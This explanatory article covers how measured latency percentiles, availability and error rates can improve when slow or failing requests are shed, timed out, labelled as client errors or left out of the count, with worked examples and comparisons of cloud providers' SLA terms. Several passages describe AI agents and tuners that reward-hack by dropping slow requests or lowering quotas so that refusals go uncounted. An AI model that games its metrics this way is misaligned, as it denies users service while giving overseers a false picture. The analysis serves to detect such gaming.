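# Improving measured latency and availability by dropping, shedding or excluding requests

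## Requests, latency, availability and the programs that tune them

An online service is a program that answers requests sent over a network, such as a phone's request for a map or a store's request to charge a card. The people who run these services judge them by latency (how long answers take), error rate (how often requests fail) and availability (the share of requests that succeed). Each figure covers a set of requests that rarely includes every one users made or tried to make. A figure can therefore improve because the service became faster or more reliable, or because slow and failing requests dropped out of the set. The difference matters most when a program, rather than a person, adjusts the service and keeps whatever changes improve the figure.

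### The path of a request

When a shopper taps "buy" in a phone app, the app (the client) sends a request across the network to a load balancer, a machine that spreads incoming requests over many servers. The server that receives the request holds it in a queue until a worker is free, does the work (often by sending requests of its own to databases and other services) and returns the answer along the same route. All this takes a fraction of a second when traffic is light, but when traffic is heavy the request can fail at nearly every step.

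A request may never leave the user's phone. Google's *Handling Overload*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, describes client software that tracks how many requests it attempted and how many the server accepted over the last two minutes. Once attempts reach a set multiple of acceptances, usually two, the client starts to refuse some new requests itself. Those requests fail without reaching the network, so no server can count them.

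A request that does get sent may reach a load balancer that is full. The Amazon engineer Yanacek writes in *Using load shedding to avoid overload* that an older Amazon load balancer held excess requests in a "surge queue", whereas its successor rejects them. A server that receives a request from the queue cannot determine how long the request waited there. When the queue fills up, clients receive a 503, the standard error code for an unavailable service.

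Requests can also wait at the server. The operating system holds them in buffers until the server program reads them. According to Yanacek, in extreme overload so many pile up there that clients have given up by the time the server reads their requests. The program usually has its own queue as well. Amazon's teams limit how long a request may stay in that queue and discard any that exceed the limit, reasoning that newer requests are more likely to be answered in time.

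A timeout is the limit after which a client or server gives up on a request. When a client times out, its user sees an error, but the server may still finish the work and log a success. Clients also tend to retry the request. In an example from Google, a datacentre rejects most of the requests it receives, and clients that try each request up to three times increase the traffic to almost three times its original size. If each client also retries only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests, the traffic grows to about 1.1 times its original size.

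Requests can go missing from monitoring when servers refuse connections, as happened during the launch of the game Pokémon GO in 2016. Google's *Managing Load* reports that after Niantic, the game's maker, moved its traffic to Google's load balancer, both companies discovered that true demand was 200% higher than they had previously observed. Niantic's front-end machines could not keep up with the incoming connections, and the monitoring of inbound requests did not count the connections they refused. Both companies concluded that they should measure load as close to the client as possible.

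The clocks along the path disagree too. For the shopper, time starts at the tap. Latency, or response time, means the time from when a request is made, or should have been made, until its answer arrives. Service time is the part of it in which something is working on the request, without the waiting. NoSQLBench's *Timing Terms Explained*, from the manual of a tool for load-testing databases, gives the relation as

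response time = wait time + service time

and counts the wait from the moment the request was expected to start. Where waiting ends and service begins depends on who holds the stopwatch. NoSQLBench takes the requester's side, so the wait ends when the client actually starts the operation, and any later queueing inside the server falls under service time. An engineer at the server would draw the line elsewhere.

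A load balancer starts measuring latency after the shopper has started waiting. Amazon's documentation, *CloudWatch metrics for your Classic Load Balancer*, defines latency as the time from when the balancer sends the request to a server until that server begins to reply. Suppose a request spends 900 ms in the surge queue and the server then takes 100 ms to start its reply. The shopper waits at least a second, but the metric reads 100 ms. That reading is correct by Amazon's definition, but someone who sees "latency" on a dashboard could easily take it for the shopper's wait.

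Request counts have the same problem. In an older edition of AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Your Application Load Balancer*, which documents a newer product, the request count includes only requests to which a server behind the balancer responded. Connections that the balancer rejected at its connection limit have a separate counter. *Application Elastic Load Balancing (ELB) metrics*, from the monitoring company SolarWinds, defines the same metric as the number of requests for which the balancer could choose a server. A request that reached a server but never got a response would count only under the SolarWinds definition. The two definitions may describe different versions of the product, but anyone who divides by this count needs to find out which one applies.

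### The figures

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests in 100 seconds and answers all of them correctly. It takes 100 ms to answer each of 9,800 requests and 3 seconds to answer each of the other 200.

The average latency, 158 ms, matches no user's experience and hides the slow requests, so engineers prefer percentiles. A percentile latency is the latency that the stated share of recorded requests did not exceed. When the requests are sorted from fastest to slowest, the 50th percentile, or p50, is the latency of the 5,000th request, which is 100 ms. The p99 is the latency of the 9,900th request, which is 3 seconds because the slow requests begin at position 9,801. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, another chapter of the handbook, recommends high percentiles because they show a plausible worst case. It adds that people tend to prefer a slightly slower system to one whose response times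 vary a lot.

A service level objective (SLO) is a target for a measured figure. Suppose this service's SLO is "p99 below 500 ms". The service misses it, with a p99 six times the limit. Its SLO attainment, the share of counted requests that met the 500 ms limit, is 98%, and the target requires at least 99%.

Availability is the share of counted requests that the service answered successfully. Measured at the server, this service's availability is 100%. But if the clients had a timeout of 2 seconds, 200 requests would have ended in an error, and availability measured at the clients would be 98%. Yanacek describes a more extreme case, in which a service's median latency equals the client's timeout, so half of the requests time out and availability falls to 50%. In both cases requests fail because the service is slow, though no part of it has broken.

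Offered load is all the requests that clients send or would have sent, whether or not the service accepts them. Goodput is the number of requests per second that the service answers correctly and within their latency limit. In the example, offered load is 100 requests per second and goodput, with a limit of 500 ms, is 98. Goodput can fall far below offered load when a server is overloaded, because the server spends more and more of its capacity on switching between tasks and on producing answers that nobody is still waiting for.

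The usual defence against overload is load shedding, in which the service deliberately rejects some requests so that it can serve the others. Admission control is the rule for deciding which requests to accept as they arrive. Yanacek describes the aim as answering accepted requests before the client times out, so that overload affects only the excess requests. Throttling is a broader term, which Microsoft's *Design throttling to improve resilience* uses for delaying requests as well as rejecting them. Load shedding is ordinary good practice, and rejecting requests is no evidence of anything improper.

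The definitions don't specify which requests to count. Google describes availability as, in many cases, the fraction of "well-formed" requests that succeed, so somebody must decide which requests are well-formed. The same chapter advises teams to write down, for each figure, how often and where they measure it and "which requests are included". When a program is used to improve a figure, the choice of which requests to include determines how much the program can improve the figure by removing requests from the count.

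### The programs

A tuner is a program that changes a running system's settings to improve a measured score. A tuner that acts continuously is called a controller. Tuners follow a loop that Google describes for human operators: measure the service, compare the measurement with the target, work out what change would close the gap, make that change, and measure again.

| Setting | What it controls |
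|---|---|
| Queue length | How many requests may wait before the server turns the next one away |
| Concurrency limit | How many requests the server works on at once |
| Timeout | How long a client or server waits before it gives up |
| Admission threshold | How busy the server may be before it rejects new requests |
| Retries | How many times a client sends a failed request again |
| Routing | Which server or region receives the request |

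All the settings that a tuner changes affect how quickly the service answers requests, and most also affect which requests get an answer. After each change, the tuner receives feedback, which consists of measurements from the service's instruments. It computes its score, such as p99 latency, from this feedback and has no other information about users.

The simplest tuners follow fixed rules that an engineer wrote. Google's servers, for example, count the threads (strands of work) that are running or ready to run, smooth that count over time, and start rejecting requests when it exceeds the number of available processors. Such a rule is easy to inspect because it does the same thing every time, and it does only what its author thought of.

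Search methods try out settings and keep the ones that score best. The best known is Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model of how the score depends on the settings, uses the model to choose the next combination to test, measures the result and updates the model. *Domain-Knowledge Driven Configuration Tuning of Kubernetes Workloads* (2026) explains that the method explores large numbers of configurations efficiently without needing an explicit function to optimise. *AutoTune* (2021) reports that the method works well for setting the resources of a single service, but calls it impractical for an application made of many different small services that interact. *AutoTune* instead uses a cruder search that can handle the larger space.

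In reinforcement learning, a program learns from repeated trials which action to take in each situation, guided by a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning Based Orchestration for Elastic Services* (2019) uses one of the simplest forms, a table with a row for each state of the system and a column for each configuration the program could choose. Each cell holds the expected reward for that choice in that state. The state includes whether the service met its requirements in the previous step. *Automated Performance Tuning for Highly-Configurable Software Systems* (2020) applied reinforcement learning to the configuration options of four large server programs and reports long-term performance gains of up to 30%, once the learning had settled, which took an average of 20.5 hours.

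The designer has to write the reward, and small choices in it matter. *SafeTail* (2024), a scheduler that can use extra computing resources for redundancy to reduce the slowest response times, bases its reward on how the latency it achieves compares with a target. It receives the full reward for hitting the target exactly, however many resources it uses, but a negative reward for beating the target with more redundancy than necessary. This is a sensible way to discourage waste. It also shows that such a program is trained to respond faster only where the formula rewards it.

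The newest tuners are AI agents, which are language models that call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. *LOCAA* (2026), whose own agent tunes data-compression software, describes the general pattern as observing the system, reasoning about the objective, acting and adapting to the feedback. In *AutoPass*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) let a language model query a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, and revise its optimisation options based on measured run times. The agents of *Auriga* (2026) tune the configuration of a blockchain network and run their own load tests to measure each configuration, so the program under evaluation also at least partly controls the measurement. One of them raises the sending rate in coarse steps until throughput nears its maximum, then in finer ones, because beyond that point the network overloads and performance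 collapses.

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds to alerts from live production systems. The agent investigates, picks a remedy and waits for a set period. It then stops if the alert has cleared and investigates again if it hasn't. A human engineer must approve remedies for critical operations, but the agent may act alone on minor incidents. It cannot change the infrastructure directly. A separate control program first runs safety checks, including a dry run, and can send a request back for human approval. These checks are meant to keep the agent from breaking something. An alert can also clear because the requests behind it are no longer counted, which is a different problem and harder to notice because nothing appears broken.

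Reward hacking means improving the score that stands for a goal without achieving the goal. It does not require intent to deceive, because a program that keeps whatever changes score well will keep one that distorts the measurement as readily as one that speeds up the service. A latency tuner's goal is faster responses for users, and its score is a latency percentile over recorded requests. Any change that lowers the percentile without making responses faster is a hack.

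Even a fixed rule can go wrong in this way. Google gives the example of an invented dress shop, Dressy, which runs its app in three regions behind a load balancer that sends traffic wherever processors seem to have room. The shop's engineers turn on load shedding, so that a server returns errors to new requests once its processor use reaches a threshold. Region A reaches the threshold slightly before the others. Returning an error uses almost no processor time, so the average processor time per request in region A appears to fall, and the balancer sends more traffic there because it rates the region as the most efficient. Region A ends up with 400 requests per second, most of which get errors, while the other two regions get 40 each and are nearly idle. Customers complain, but by the balancer's measure all three regions are equally loaded. Google's remedy is to count each error as 120% processor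 use, so that a region full of errors looks overloaded.

The balancer in that story applied a fixed rule to one misleading number. A search method or a learning controller tries many settings, and an agent may be able to edit the code that does the counting. These programs therefore have more ways to arrive at a misleading number, and a reason to keep it if it improves their score. Suppose one of them tunes the service with the 10,000 requests and is scored on p99. An hour later, p99 is 100 ms and the service meets its SLO. That result alone doesn't show whether the service got faster or slow requests were left out of the p99 calculation.

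## How leaving requests out changes a latency percentile

The p99 in that example falls from 3 seconds to 100 ms if 102 slow requests are left out of the record of 10,000. The p99 depends only on the sorted list of recorded requests, so removing slow ones moves the 99% mark towards the fast requests.

### Removing slow requests

An objective of "p99 below 500 ms" allows at most 1% of the counted requests to take longer. Engineers call this allowance the error budget. In an example on Roberto's blog, a service with a 99% target receives a million requests in a week, so its error budget is 10,000 slow requests.

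Write q for the allowed slow share and s for the actual one. Now suppose that slow requests amounting to a share x of all traffic disappear from the record. The slow share among the remaining requests is

(s − x) / (1 − x)

and the service meets its target once this is no larger than q. Multiplying out gives s − x ≤ q − qx, and therefore

x ≥ (s − q) / (1 − q)

In the running example s is 2% and q is 1%, so x must be at least 0.01 / 0.99, or 1.01% of traffic. That is 101.01 of the 10,000 requests, which rounds up to 102. Removing 102 slow requests leaves 9,898, of which 98 are slow, and the p99 is the 9,800th request, at 100 ms. With only 101 removed, the p99 would be the 9,801st of 9,899 requests, still at 3 seconds. Removing the 102nd request therefore lowers the p99 by 2.9 seconds, although no request gets a faster answer. Removing all 102 lowers the mean much less, from 158 ms to 129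 ms.

The p99 drops suddenly because every request in the example takes either 100 ms or 3 seconds. Real latencies are more spread out, so their p99 would fall in smaller steps. The formula still holds, because it depends only on how many requests exceed the limit.

A service closer to its target needs to leave out fewer requests. If 1.1% of requests are slow, leaving out 11 slow requests in 10,000 is enough. A stricter percentile requires leaving out more. If the objective allowed only 0.1% of requests to be slow, 191 of the 200 slow ones would have to be left out.

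It takes fewer removals to change the p99 of a low-traffic service. IBM points out in a support article on database latency that at 5 requests per second, a one-minute window holds 300 requests, so the p99 depends on only 3 of them. If 6 of the 300 are slow, removing 4 of the slow ones brings that minute's p99 within its target. The p99 can also meet the target by chance. If slow requests occur independently at a rate of 2%, about 15% of such minutes will contain three or fewer, and the p99 in those minutes is 100 ms. A tuner that tries each setting for one minute could easily mistake this chance improvement for an effect of the setting.

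The formula assumes that every removed request is a slow one. This is realistic for a program that edits the record afterwards, since it can look up each latency. A program that rejects requests on arrival has to guess which ones will be slow. If a share h of the requests it rejects would have been slow, and the rejections leave no record, the same algebra gives

x ≥ (s − q) / (h − q)

The program has to reject about 2% of traffic to meet the target when half the guesses are right, and 11% when one in ten is right. Poor guesses can therefore still meet the target, but the program has to reject more traffic, which is harder to overlook.

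### Removing requests at random

A program that rejects requests at random rejects slow ones at the same rate as the rest, so h equals s and the formula gives x = 100%, which means the program never reaches the target. If it rejects 1,000 of the 10,000 requests, about 20 of those will be slow. Roughly 180 of the remaining 9,000 will also be slow, which is still 2%.

*Some latency measurement pitfalls*, the write-up of a talk given at Twitter, takes its percentiles for whole groups of servers from a tracing tool that attempts to sample requests uniformly at random. The sample leaves out most requests, but the percentiles stay about right, apart from noise, as long as slow and fast requests are equally likely to be left out.

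The exception is random rejection that takes work off the server, because the remaining requests may then wait less. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, one server handles requests that arrive at random and need randomly varying amounts of work. The p99 response time in seconds is about 4.6 divided by the spare capacity, which is the number of requests per second that the server could handle minus the number that arrive. If the server can handle 100 requests per second and receives 95, its p99 is 921 ms. Rejecting 5% of them at random lowers the arrival rate to 90.25 per second and the p99 to 472 ms, which is a real gain for the requests it accepts. If the server receives only 50 requests per second, rejecting 5% lowers the p99 only from 92 ms to 88 ms.

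Latency measured in production also varies with traffic. In *One line of Python, and a 3× drop in p99*, Dragunchev (2026) describes how SoundCloud removed one log statement from a service and its p99 fell from about 48 ms to about 18 ms. In the first hour after the change, when daily traffic was at its lowest, the p99 touched 5 ms. Dragunchev accepts the 5 ms reading as real but says it is not the one to quote, though a less scrupulous engineer could report it to make the improvement look larger.

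### Cutting requests off at a timeout

A timeout can lower the percentile even when all 10,000 requests stay in the record. Suppose clients give up after 2 seconds and the monitoring records each abandoned request at 2 seconds. The 200 slow requests then count as 2 seconds instead of 3, so the p99 is 2 seconds and the service still misses its 500 ms objective. With a 400 ms timeout, the p99 is 400 ms and the service meets the objective, but 200 users who would have received an answer after 3 seconds now receive an error.

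No recorded latency can exceed the timeout, so a service with a timeout shorter than the objective's limit will always meet its latency objective, however slow it is. The entries at 400 ms are censored observations, meaning that the requests would have taken at least 400 ms, but the record does not show how much longer they would have taken.

If monitoring discards timed-out requests instead of recording them at the timeout limit, all 200 slow requests are missing from the data and the p99 is 100 ms. The same choice exists for averages. AWS's *Statistics definitions* distinguishes a trimmed mean, which ignores values beyond a boundary, from a winsorized mean, which sets them to the boundary value. With the boundary at the 99th percentile of the original data, the trimmed mean is 129 ms and the winsorized mean is 158 ms.

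Engineers often have good reasons to shorten a timeout. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a service with 1,000 worker threads that receives 1,000 requests per second and normally answers each in 100 ms, which keeps 100 threads busy. A fault then causes 5% of requests never to finish. With a timeout of 100 seconds, the stuck requests alone would need 5,000 threads, so 80.4% of all requests fail. With a timeout of 1 second, by the same arithmetic, the stuck requests would need only 50 threads and the healthy 95% would get through. In the running example, however, the 400 ms timeout helps no users, because the slow requests were not holding up the fast ones.

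### Adding fast rejections

A server can usually reject a request much faster than it can answer one. If the monitoring records rejection times along with the latencies of real answers, the rejections add fast measurements, so slow ones make up a smaller share of the total.

If the service receives 10,000 extra requests and rejects each in 1 ms, the record holds 20,000 entries, of which 200, or exactly 1%, are slow, so the p99 is 100 ms. In general, the added rejections must amount to s/q − 1 times the original traffic, where s is the fraction of original requests that are slow and q is the fraction allowed above the percentile (1% for the p99). Retries can supply much of this extra traffic, because each rejected retry adds another fast entry.

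A service needs far fewer rejections when they come from its existing requests. If it correctly predicts which requests will be slow and rejects 100 of the 200, the rejections stay in the record, which still has 10,000 entries. Only 100 of those are slow, so the p99 is 100 ms. Reaching the same p99 by removing slow requests from the record took 102 removals, because each one also reduced the total.

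Dilution also lets a service meet its latency target by rejecting requests at random. If it rejects a share x, the slow share of the full record falls from s to s(1 − x), which meets the target when x reaches 1 − q/s. In the example, rejecting a random 50% of requests lowers the p99 to 100 ms.

Yanacek, writing for Amazon, describes a service that sheds 60% of its traffic and whose median latency "might look pretty amazing" even though its successful requests are very slow. Suppose that the service receives 10,000 requests, rejects 6,000 in 1 ms each and answers 4,000 in 3 seconds each. The median is the 5,000th entry in the sorted list, which is a 1 ms rejection. The p99 is still 3 seconds, because the rejections fill only the lowest 60% of the list. When every successful answer is slow, rejections lower only the percentiles below the rejected share, so someone who compares the median with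 the p99 will notice the discrepancy. Yanacek repeats the warning in the Amazon Builders' Library article *Instrumenting distributed systems for operational visibility*, which says that latency can look "deceptively good" when clients start being throttled at a high rate.

Whether a percentile includes rejected requests also matters when a controller uses it to decide what to admit. *Self-\* overload control for distributed web systems* (2008) describes an admission rule that periodically checks the 95th-percentile response time of each tier of a web system. If any tier exceeds a threshold, the system refuses new user sessions and accepts only requests from sessions already under way. It accepts new sessions again once every tier is below the threshold. The paper criticises this on/off rule because it makes response times oscillate. If the 95th percentile also included the system's own fast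 rejections, rejecting more sessions would lower it whether or not the admitted sessions got faster, and the system could start accepting new sessions while still overloaded.

Dilution affects composite scores too. Apdex, a common satisfaction score, adds the requests answered within a target time to half of those answered within a longer, tolerable time, and divides by the total. Prometheus' *Histograms and summaries*, from the manual of a widely used monitoring system, gives sample queries for Apdex. It notes that a strictly correct calculation would exclude failed requests from the satisfied and tolerated groups, but the queries leave this step out for simplicity. With a target of 300 ms and a tolerable limit of 1.2 seconds, the running example scores 0.98. If the service rejects all 200 slow requests in 1 ms each, the sample queries return a perfect 1.0. GitLab's *Service Apdex* counts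 a request as satisfactory or tolerable only if it succeeded, but keeps failures in the total. Under that rule the score stays at 0.98. Amazon's example would score 0 under the same rule, compared with 0.6 from the sample queries.

### Shifting the mix towards cheap requests

Suppose the shop's fast requests are product pages, which take 100 ms, and its slow ones are order-history exports, which take 3 seconds. If 100 of the 200 exports are replaced by product pages, the total stays at 10,000 and the slow share is 1%. The p99 is then 100 ms, although both kinds of request take as long as before.

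The mix of requests can change for harmless reasons, such as an advertising campaign that brings in visitors who only browse. It can also change as a side effect of settings that a tuner controls. Google cautions that short deadlines can make demanding requests, such as those with large payloads or heavy computation, fail consistently. Customers who have watched an export fail several times may stop asking for one. The failures then stop too, and the remaining requests succeed quickly. The shop has in effect lost a feature, but neither the error rate nor the latency of successful requests would reveal the problem.

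Measuring latency separately for each kind of request exposes the shift. Amazon Builders' Library suggests this for operations whose speed depends on the size of the input or response, with one latency metric for small requests and another for large ones. In the example, the latency figure for large requests would stay at 3 seconds, and the number of large requests would halve.

Routing can change the mix of fast and slow requests at each server even when the overall mix stays the same. *Some latency measurement pitfalls* reports that the most common latency target at Twitter was the average of individual servers' 99th percentiles. If the requests in the running example are spread evenly over 100 servers, each handles 98 fast requests and 2 slow ones. Every server then has a p99 of 3 seconds, as does the average. If all 200 slow requests go to two of the servers instead, the other 98 have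 a p99 of 100 ms, and the average falls to 158 ms. The service still answers the same requests in the same times and records all of them, and the p99 over all requests is still 3 seconds. A tuner that controls routing and is scored on the average would improve its score by making this change.

The same talk describes a related error with averages that give each datacentre equal weight. Lightly loaded servers tend to be faster, so moving traffic away from a datacentre often lowers this average while users wait longer. Suppose two datacentres each answer 5,000 requests at 200 ms per request. After the move, one answers 9,900 at 300 ms each and the other answers 100 at 50 ms each. The unweighted average drops from 200 ms to 175 ms, but users now wait 297.5 ms on average.

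### Keeping failures out of the latency figure

Amazon addresses dilution by timing successful responses separately and using that timer for dashboards and alarms. In the 60% example, the dashboard would then show the 3-second median of successful requests.

Measuring only successes, however, does not correct the p99 in the running example. Suppose the service rejects 102 slow requests in 1 ms each. With all 10,000 entries in the record, the p99 is 100 ms because the fast rejections dilute the sample. With only the 9,898 successes, the p99 is still 100 ms because the rejected slow requests have left the sample. A latency figure restricted to successes does not get worse when a program turns a slow success into a failure.

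The team therefore needs to count failures alongside the latency figure. Yanacek writes that Amazon's teams record which client sent each rejected request and which operation it called, and set alarms for any significant volume of rejections. The Amazon Builders' Library recommends keeping a separate counter for each reason a request can fail, and logging a request's details before validation or throttling can reject it. A request rejected before it is logged is missing from both the failure count and the latency figure. The team also has to decide which requests to count in the denominator of a failure rate.

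A count of failures does not measure how long they took. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* also recommends separating successful from failed requests, but it warns against just filtering errors out, because "a slow error is even worse than a fast error". If the 200 slow requests each failed after 3 seconds, the p99 of successes would be 100 ms and the error rate 2%, the same as if the service had rejected them immediately. Only the latency of the errors would show the 3-second waits.

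### Two services with the same chart

Suppose two teams start from the running example. Team A repairs a slow database query, and 102 of the 200 slow requests now take 100 ms. Team B's tuner learns to recognise 102 of the slow requests and refuses them before they are recorded, so about 1% of users get no answer. Both services then show a median and p99 of 100 ms, and a 99.9th percentile of 3 seconds. Team B's request count is 1% lower, which nobody would notice in ordinary traffic.

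Team A's change made responses faster and team B's did not, so only team B's is a hack under the definition used here. Team B's users are worse off, because it also answers 102 fewer requests than before. Team B could argue that refusing a request that would have taken 3 seconds does no harm, since the answer would have missed the 500 ms objective anyway. Goodput supports this argument, since it stayed at 98 requests per second. But the shopper would probably prefer a payment that goes through after 3 seconds to one that is refused.

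The objection is stronger if refusing some requests speeds up the others. Suppose team C's slow requests were all waiting in an overloaded queue. Its service refuses 102 requests at random, the queue clears, and every remaining request takes 100 ms.

| Service | Answered in 100 ms | Answered in 3 s | Refused | p99 of recorded requests | Goodput per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 9,800 | 200 | 0 | 3 s | 98.00 |
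| Team A, repaired query | 9,902 | 98 | 0 | 100 ms | 99.02 |
| Team B, refused slow requests | 9,800 | 98 | 102 | 100 ms | 98.00 |
| Team C, cleared the queue | 9,898 | 0 | 102 | 100 ms | 98.98 |

Teams B and C refused the same number of users and have the same p99. Team B's refusals improved only its measured latency, while Team C's also gave nearly 200 other people faster answers, which is reflected in its goodput.

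## Which requests an availability or error figure counts

Teams B and C each refused 102 requests, so their availability should have fallen. The reported figure falls only if refusals count as failures. Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *Meaningful Availability*, a paper from Google, give the general form of every availability figure:

availability = good service / total demanded service

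Suppose a service refuses 150 of 10,000 requests and answers the other 9,850. Its availability is 98.5% if the refused requests count toward the total but not as good requests. It is 100% if the total excludes them, or if "good" means "not an error" and the refusals aren't recorded as errors.

### How a refusal drops out of the count

Web services attach a three-digit status code to each response. Codes in the 200s (2xx) indicate success, 4xx codes indicate a client error, and 5xx codes indicate a server error. An overloaded server can refuse a request with a 503 or with a 429, "too many requests". The user gets no answer in either case, but an error rate based on 5xx codes counts only the 503 as an error. The 429s may also be included in the total number of requests, which lowers the error rate. If a service refuses 6,000 of 10,000 requests with a 429 and fails 400 of the 4,000 it accepts,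 its error rate is 400 out of 10,000, or 4%, even though 10% of accepted requests failed.

A request refused before it is counted appears in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the availability or error rate. This happened with the connections that Niantic's front-end machines refused during the Pokémon GO launch.

Retries can hide refusals as well. If all 150 clients try again and succeed, counting final outcomes gives 10,000 successes out of 10,000, while counting attempts gives 10,000 out of 10,150, or 98.5%. Counting final outcomes is arguably better here, since every client got an answer, but it omits the extra wait. Counting attempts exaggerates the damage when retries fail. If each of the 150 clients tries three times and gives up, the server records 450 refusals in 10,300 attempts, and measured availability drops to 95.6%.

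Some rules exclude a request from the figure by declaring it invalid. Microsoft's guide for engineers, *How to read a service-level agreement (SLA)*, gives the example of an invented company that delivers messages by carrier pigeon. Under its contract, a request counts as failed only if the customer has retried at least three times, with growing pauses between attempts. If a customer gives up after one refusal, the request does not count as failed.

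Finally, a client may hold requests back after an error. This reduces the load on a struggling server and is good practice. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Platform Service Level Agreement (SLA)* makes customers responsible for it: they must wait at least 1 second after the first error, and the wait grows to 32 seconds as errors continue. Suppose a client normally sends one request per second and the service goes down for five minutes. If the wait doubles each time, the client sends 14 requests during the outage instead of 300. Over the hour, it records 3,300 successes and 14 failures, an availability of 99.6%. Counting all 3,600 requests the client would have sent gives 91.7%. Google's agreement avoids this distortion by counting minutes of downtime instead of failed requests.

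| What happens to the 150 refusals | Counted as good | Total counted | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| They count as failures | 9,850 | 10,000 | 98.5% |
| The server labels them as client errors | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| A machine upstream of the counter makes them | 9,850 | 9,850 | 100% |
| Retries succeed, and only final outcomes count | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| The team declares them invalid | 9,850 | 9,850 | 100% |
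| Clients hold the requests back | 9,850 | 9,850 | 100% |

### What service agreements count

A service level agreement (SLA) is a contract in which a provider promises a level of service and owes the customer a credit if it falls short. The three agreements below cover provider-hosted AI models that customers' programs call over the network.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last changed in June 2026, promises 99.5% uptime, or 95% for certain models. Its error rate is the share of "Valid Requests" that end in a 5xx code. These are requests that follow Google's documentation and "would normally result in a non-error response". Google also excludes errors caused by quotas, abuse, or a customer setting a shorter deadline than the server's default. A separate promise about speed covers only successful responses, so refused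 requests don't count against it.

When Google runs short of capacity and refuses a request, whether the refusal counts as an error depends on what the customer bought. Pay-as-you-go customers receive a 429, which Google Cloud states in its documentation "isn't counted against your error rate". Customers who have reserved standard capacity, and are using less than they paid for, receive a 5xx code, which counts. If the reserved capacity is "Single Zone", Google treats the refusal as a 5xx but leaves it out of the error rate. The 150 refusals therefore produce an error rate of 1.5% for standard reserved capacity and 0% for the other two.

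Google counts downtime only when the error rate exceeds 5% for at least five minutes in a row, so an error rate of 1.5% would leave uptime at 100%. Hauer and colleagues criticise a similar threshold in the agreement for Google's office software because it treats an error rate of 5.1% the same as one of 99%. A tuner scored on this kind of uptime could refuse one request in 25 all month without lowering its score.

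AWS separates quotas from overload more cleanly, at least in its technical documentation. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting Amazon Bedrock API Error Codes*, Bedrock, its service for hosted models, returns a 429 when a customer exceeds an account quota and a 503 when there is high demand or "temporary capacity constraints". The contract is ambiguous. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) defines an error as any request that returns "a 500 error code", which could mean code 500 alone or any code in the 500s. Only the wider reading includes the 503. If the service refused 1.5% of requests with a 503 in every interval of a month, availability would be 98.5% on the wider reading and AWS would owe a credit of 25% of the month's charges. On the narrow reading, availability would be 100% and AWS would owe no credit.

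The Bedrock agreement defines monthly availability as the average availability across the month's five-minute intervals. An interval in which the customer sent no requests counts as 100% available, even if the customer's software sent none because the service was down. If a customer sends requests for only eight hours a day and 1.5% of them fail, the monthly figure is therefore 99.5%, and the customer gets a credit of 10% instead of 25%.

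Microsoft (2025) has an equivalent rule for Azure AI Foundry Models, under which a minute without requests has an error rate of 0%. It defines an error code as a sign that an operation has failed, "such as an HTTP status code in the 5xx range". The 5xx range is only an example, so the definition could also cover a 429. Microsoft's general terms exclude attempts to "exceed prescribed quotas" and the throttling of suspected abuse, but neither exclusion mentions a shortage of capacity. A customer could therefore argue that a 429 sent because of such a shortage counts as an error.

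That argument would fail for Purview, a Microsoft data-management product, because its terms exclude every request that ends in a 4xx code. The terms for Remote Rendering, which displays 3D models, have a separate exclusion for retries of model-conversion requests. They exclude errors that a client receives by continuously repeating such a request within five minutes of the first error.

### When an exclusion is fair

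Providers have good reasons to exclude some failures. If every refusal counted, a customer could send ten times the traffic it had paid for and then claim a credit for the refusals. The provider could keep its availability figure high only by accepting the excess, which might slow the service for everyone else. Abuse and accidents on the customer's side raise the same problem. Hauer and colleagues describe a Gmail user who had given many outside services access to the account. Those services sent so many extremely large requests that the account stopped working for its owner. They argue that it would be unreasonable to call this a Gmail outage.

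In these cases the customer caused the refusal or exceeded an agreed limit. That argument for excluding the refusal doesn't apply when the customer stayed within the limit and the provider ran short of capacity. Google Cloud tells pay-as-you-go customers that a 429 "doesn't indicate that you've hit a fixed quota" and attributes it to contention for a shared resource. Google still excludes these refusals from the error rate, as it does over-quota ones. In a post on a Google developer forum, *~4–5% 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED Errors on Vertex AI*, a customer reports using far less than the quota and still getting a 429 for about 4.6% of 1,987 requests, after up to six attempts each. If the customer's own count is right, about 91 requests failed and Google counted none of them in its error rate.

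The resulting uptime doesn't measure how often users got an answer, even though the contract seems fair. Google could defend the contract by saying that it sells pay-as-you-go as a flexible product without reserved capacity. It publishes a baseline throughput for each spending tier, allows bursts above the baseline when there is room, and sells reserved capacity to customers who need more certainty. Another forum post, *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED*, suggests that a cynic might see the choice of code as a way to "fudge the stats". The post offers no evidence of such a motive, and the figure omits these refusals whatever the motive.

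A provider's own fault can also reach customers as a 429 error. In a preliminary incident report republished by the site Pingoru, Google Cloud attributes an outage of 1 hour and 58 minutes to a configuration change in a safety filter that supports all Gemini models. Customers saw both 429 and 503 errors. An error rate that counts only 5xx codes would leave out the 429s, although the same change caused both.

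A quota exclusion is also harder to justify if the quota can change. Google's exclusion covers quotas "applied by the system" as well as those listed in its documentation. If a controller scored on availability could lower customers' quotas whenever load rose, every request it refused would count as over quota, and measured availability would be 100% however many it refused.

### Weighing users instead of requests

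A request count can mislead even when it includes every refusal. If one customer sent 300 of the 10,000 requests and received all 150 refusals, that customer's availability was 50%, while availability for the service as a whole was 98.5%. OpenAI warns on its status page, in *Degraded API Performance*, that its availability figures combine all tiers, models and error types, so individual customers may see different availability.

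Hauer and colleagues identify two biases in the success ratio, their name for availability counted by requests. The ratio gives more weight to users who send more requests, and the most active users of Google's office software send about 1,000 times as many as the least active. It also depends on how people and programs react to a failure. People who give up during an outage send fewer failing requests, which makes the outage look smaller, while software that retries constantly makes it look larger.

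Their alternative, user-uptime, measures time:

user-uptime = total uptime of all users / (total uptime + total downtime of all users)

The calculation uses each user's requests as tests of the service. The time between one request and the user's next counts as uptime if the first request succeeded and as downtime if it failed. If the gap between two requests exceeds a cutoff, the user is considered inactive and the gap counts as neither. The cutoff is the 99th percentile of the gaps between a user's requests, which for Gmail is 30 minutes.

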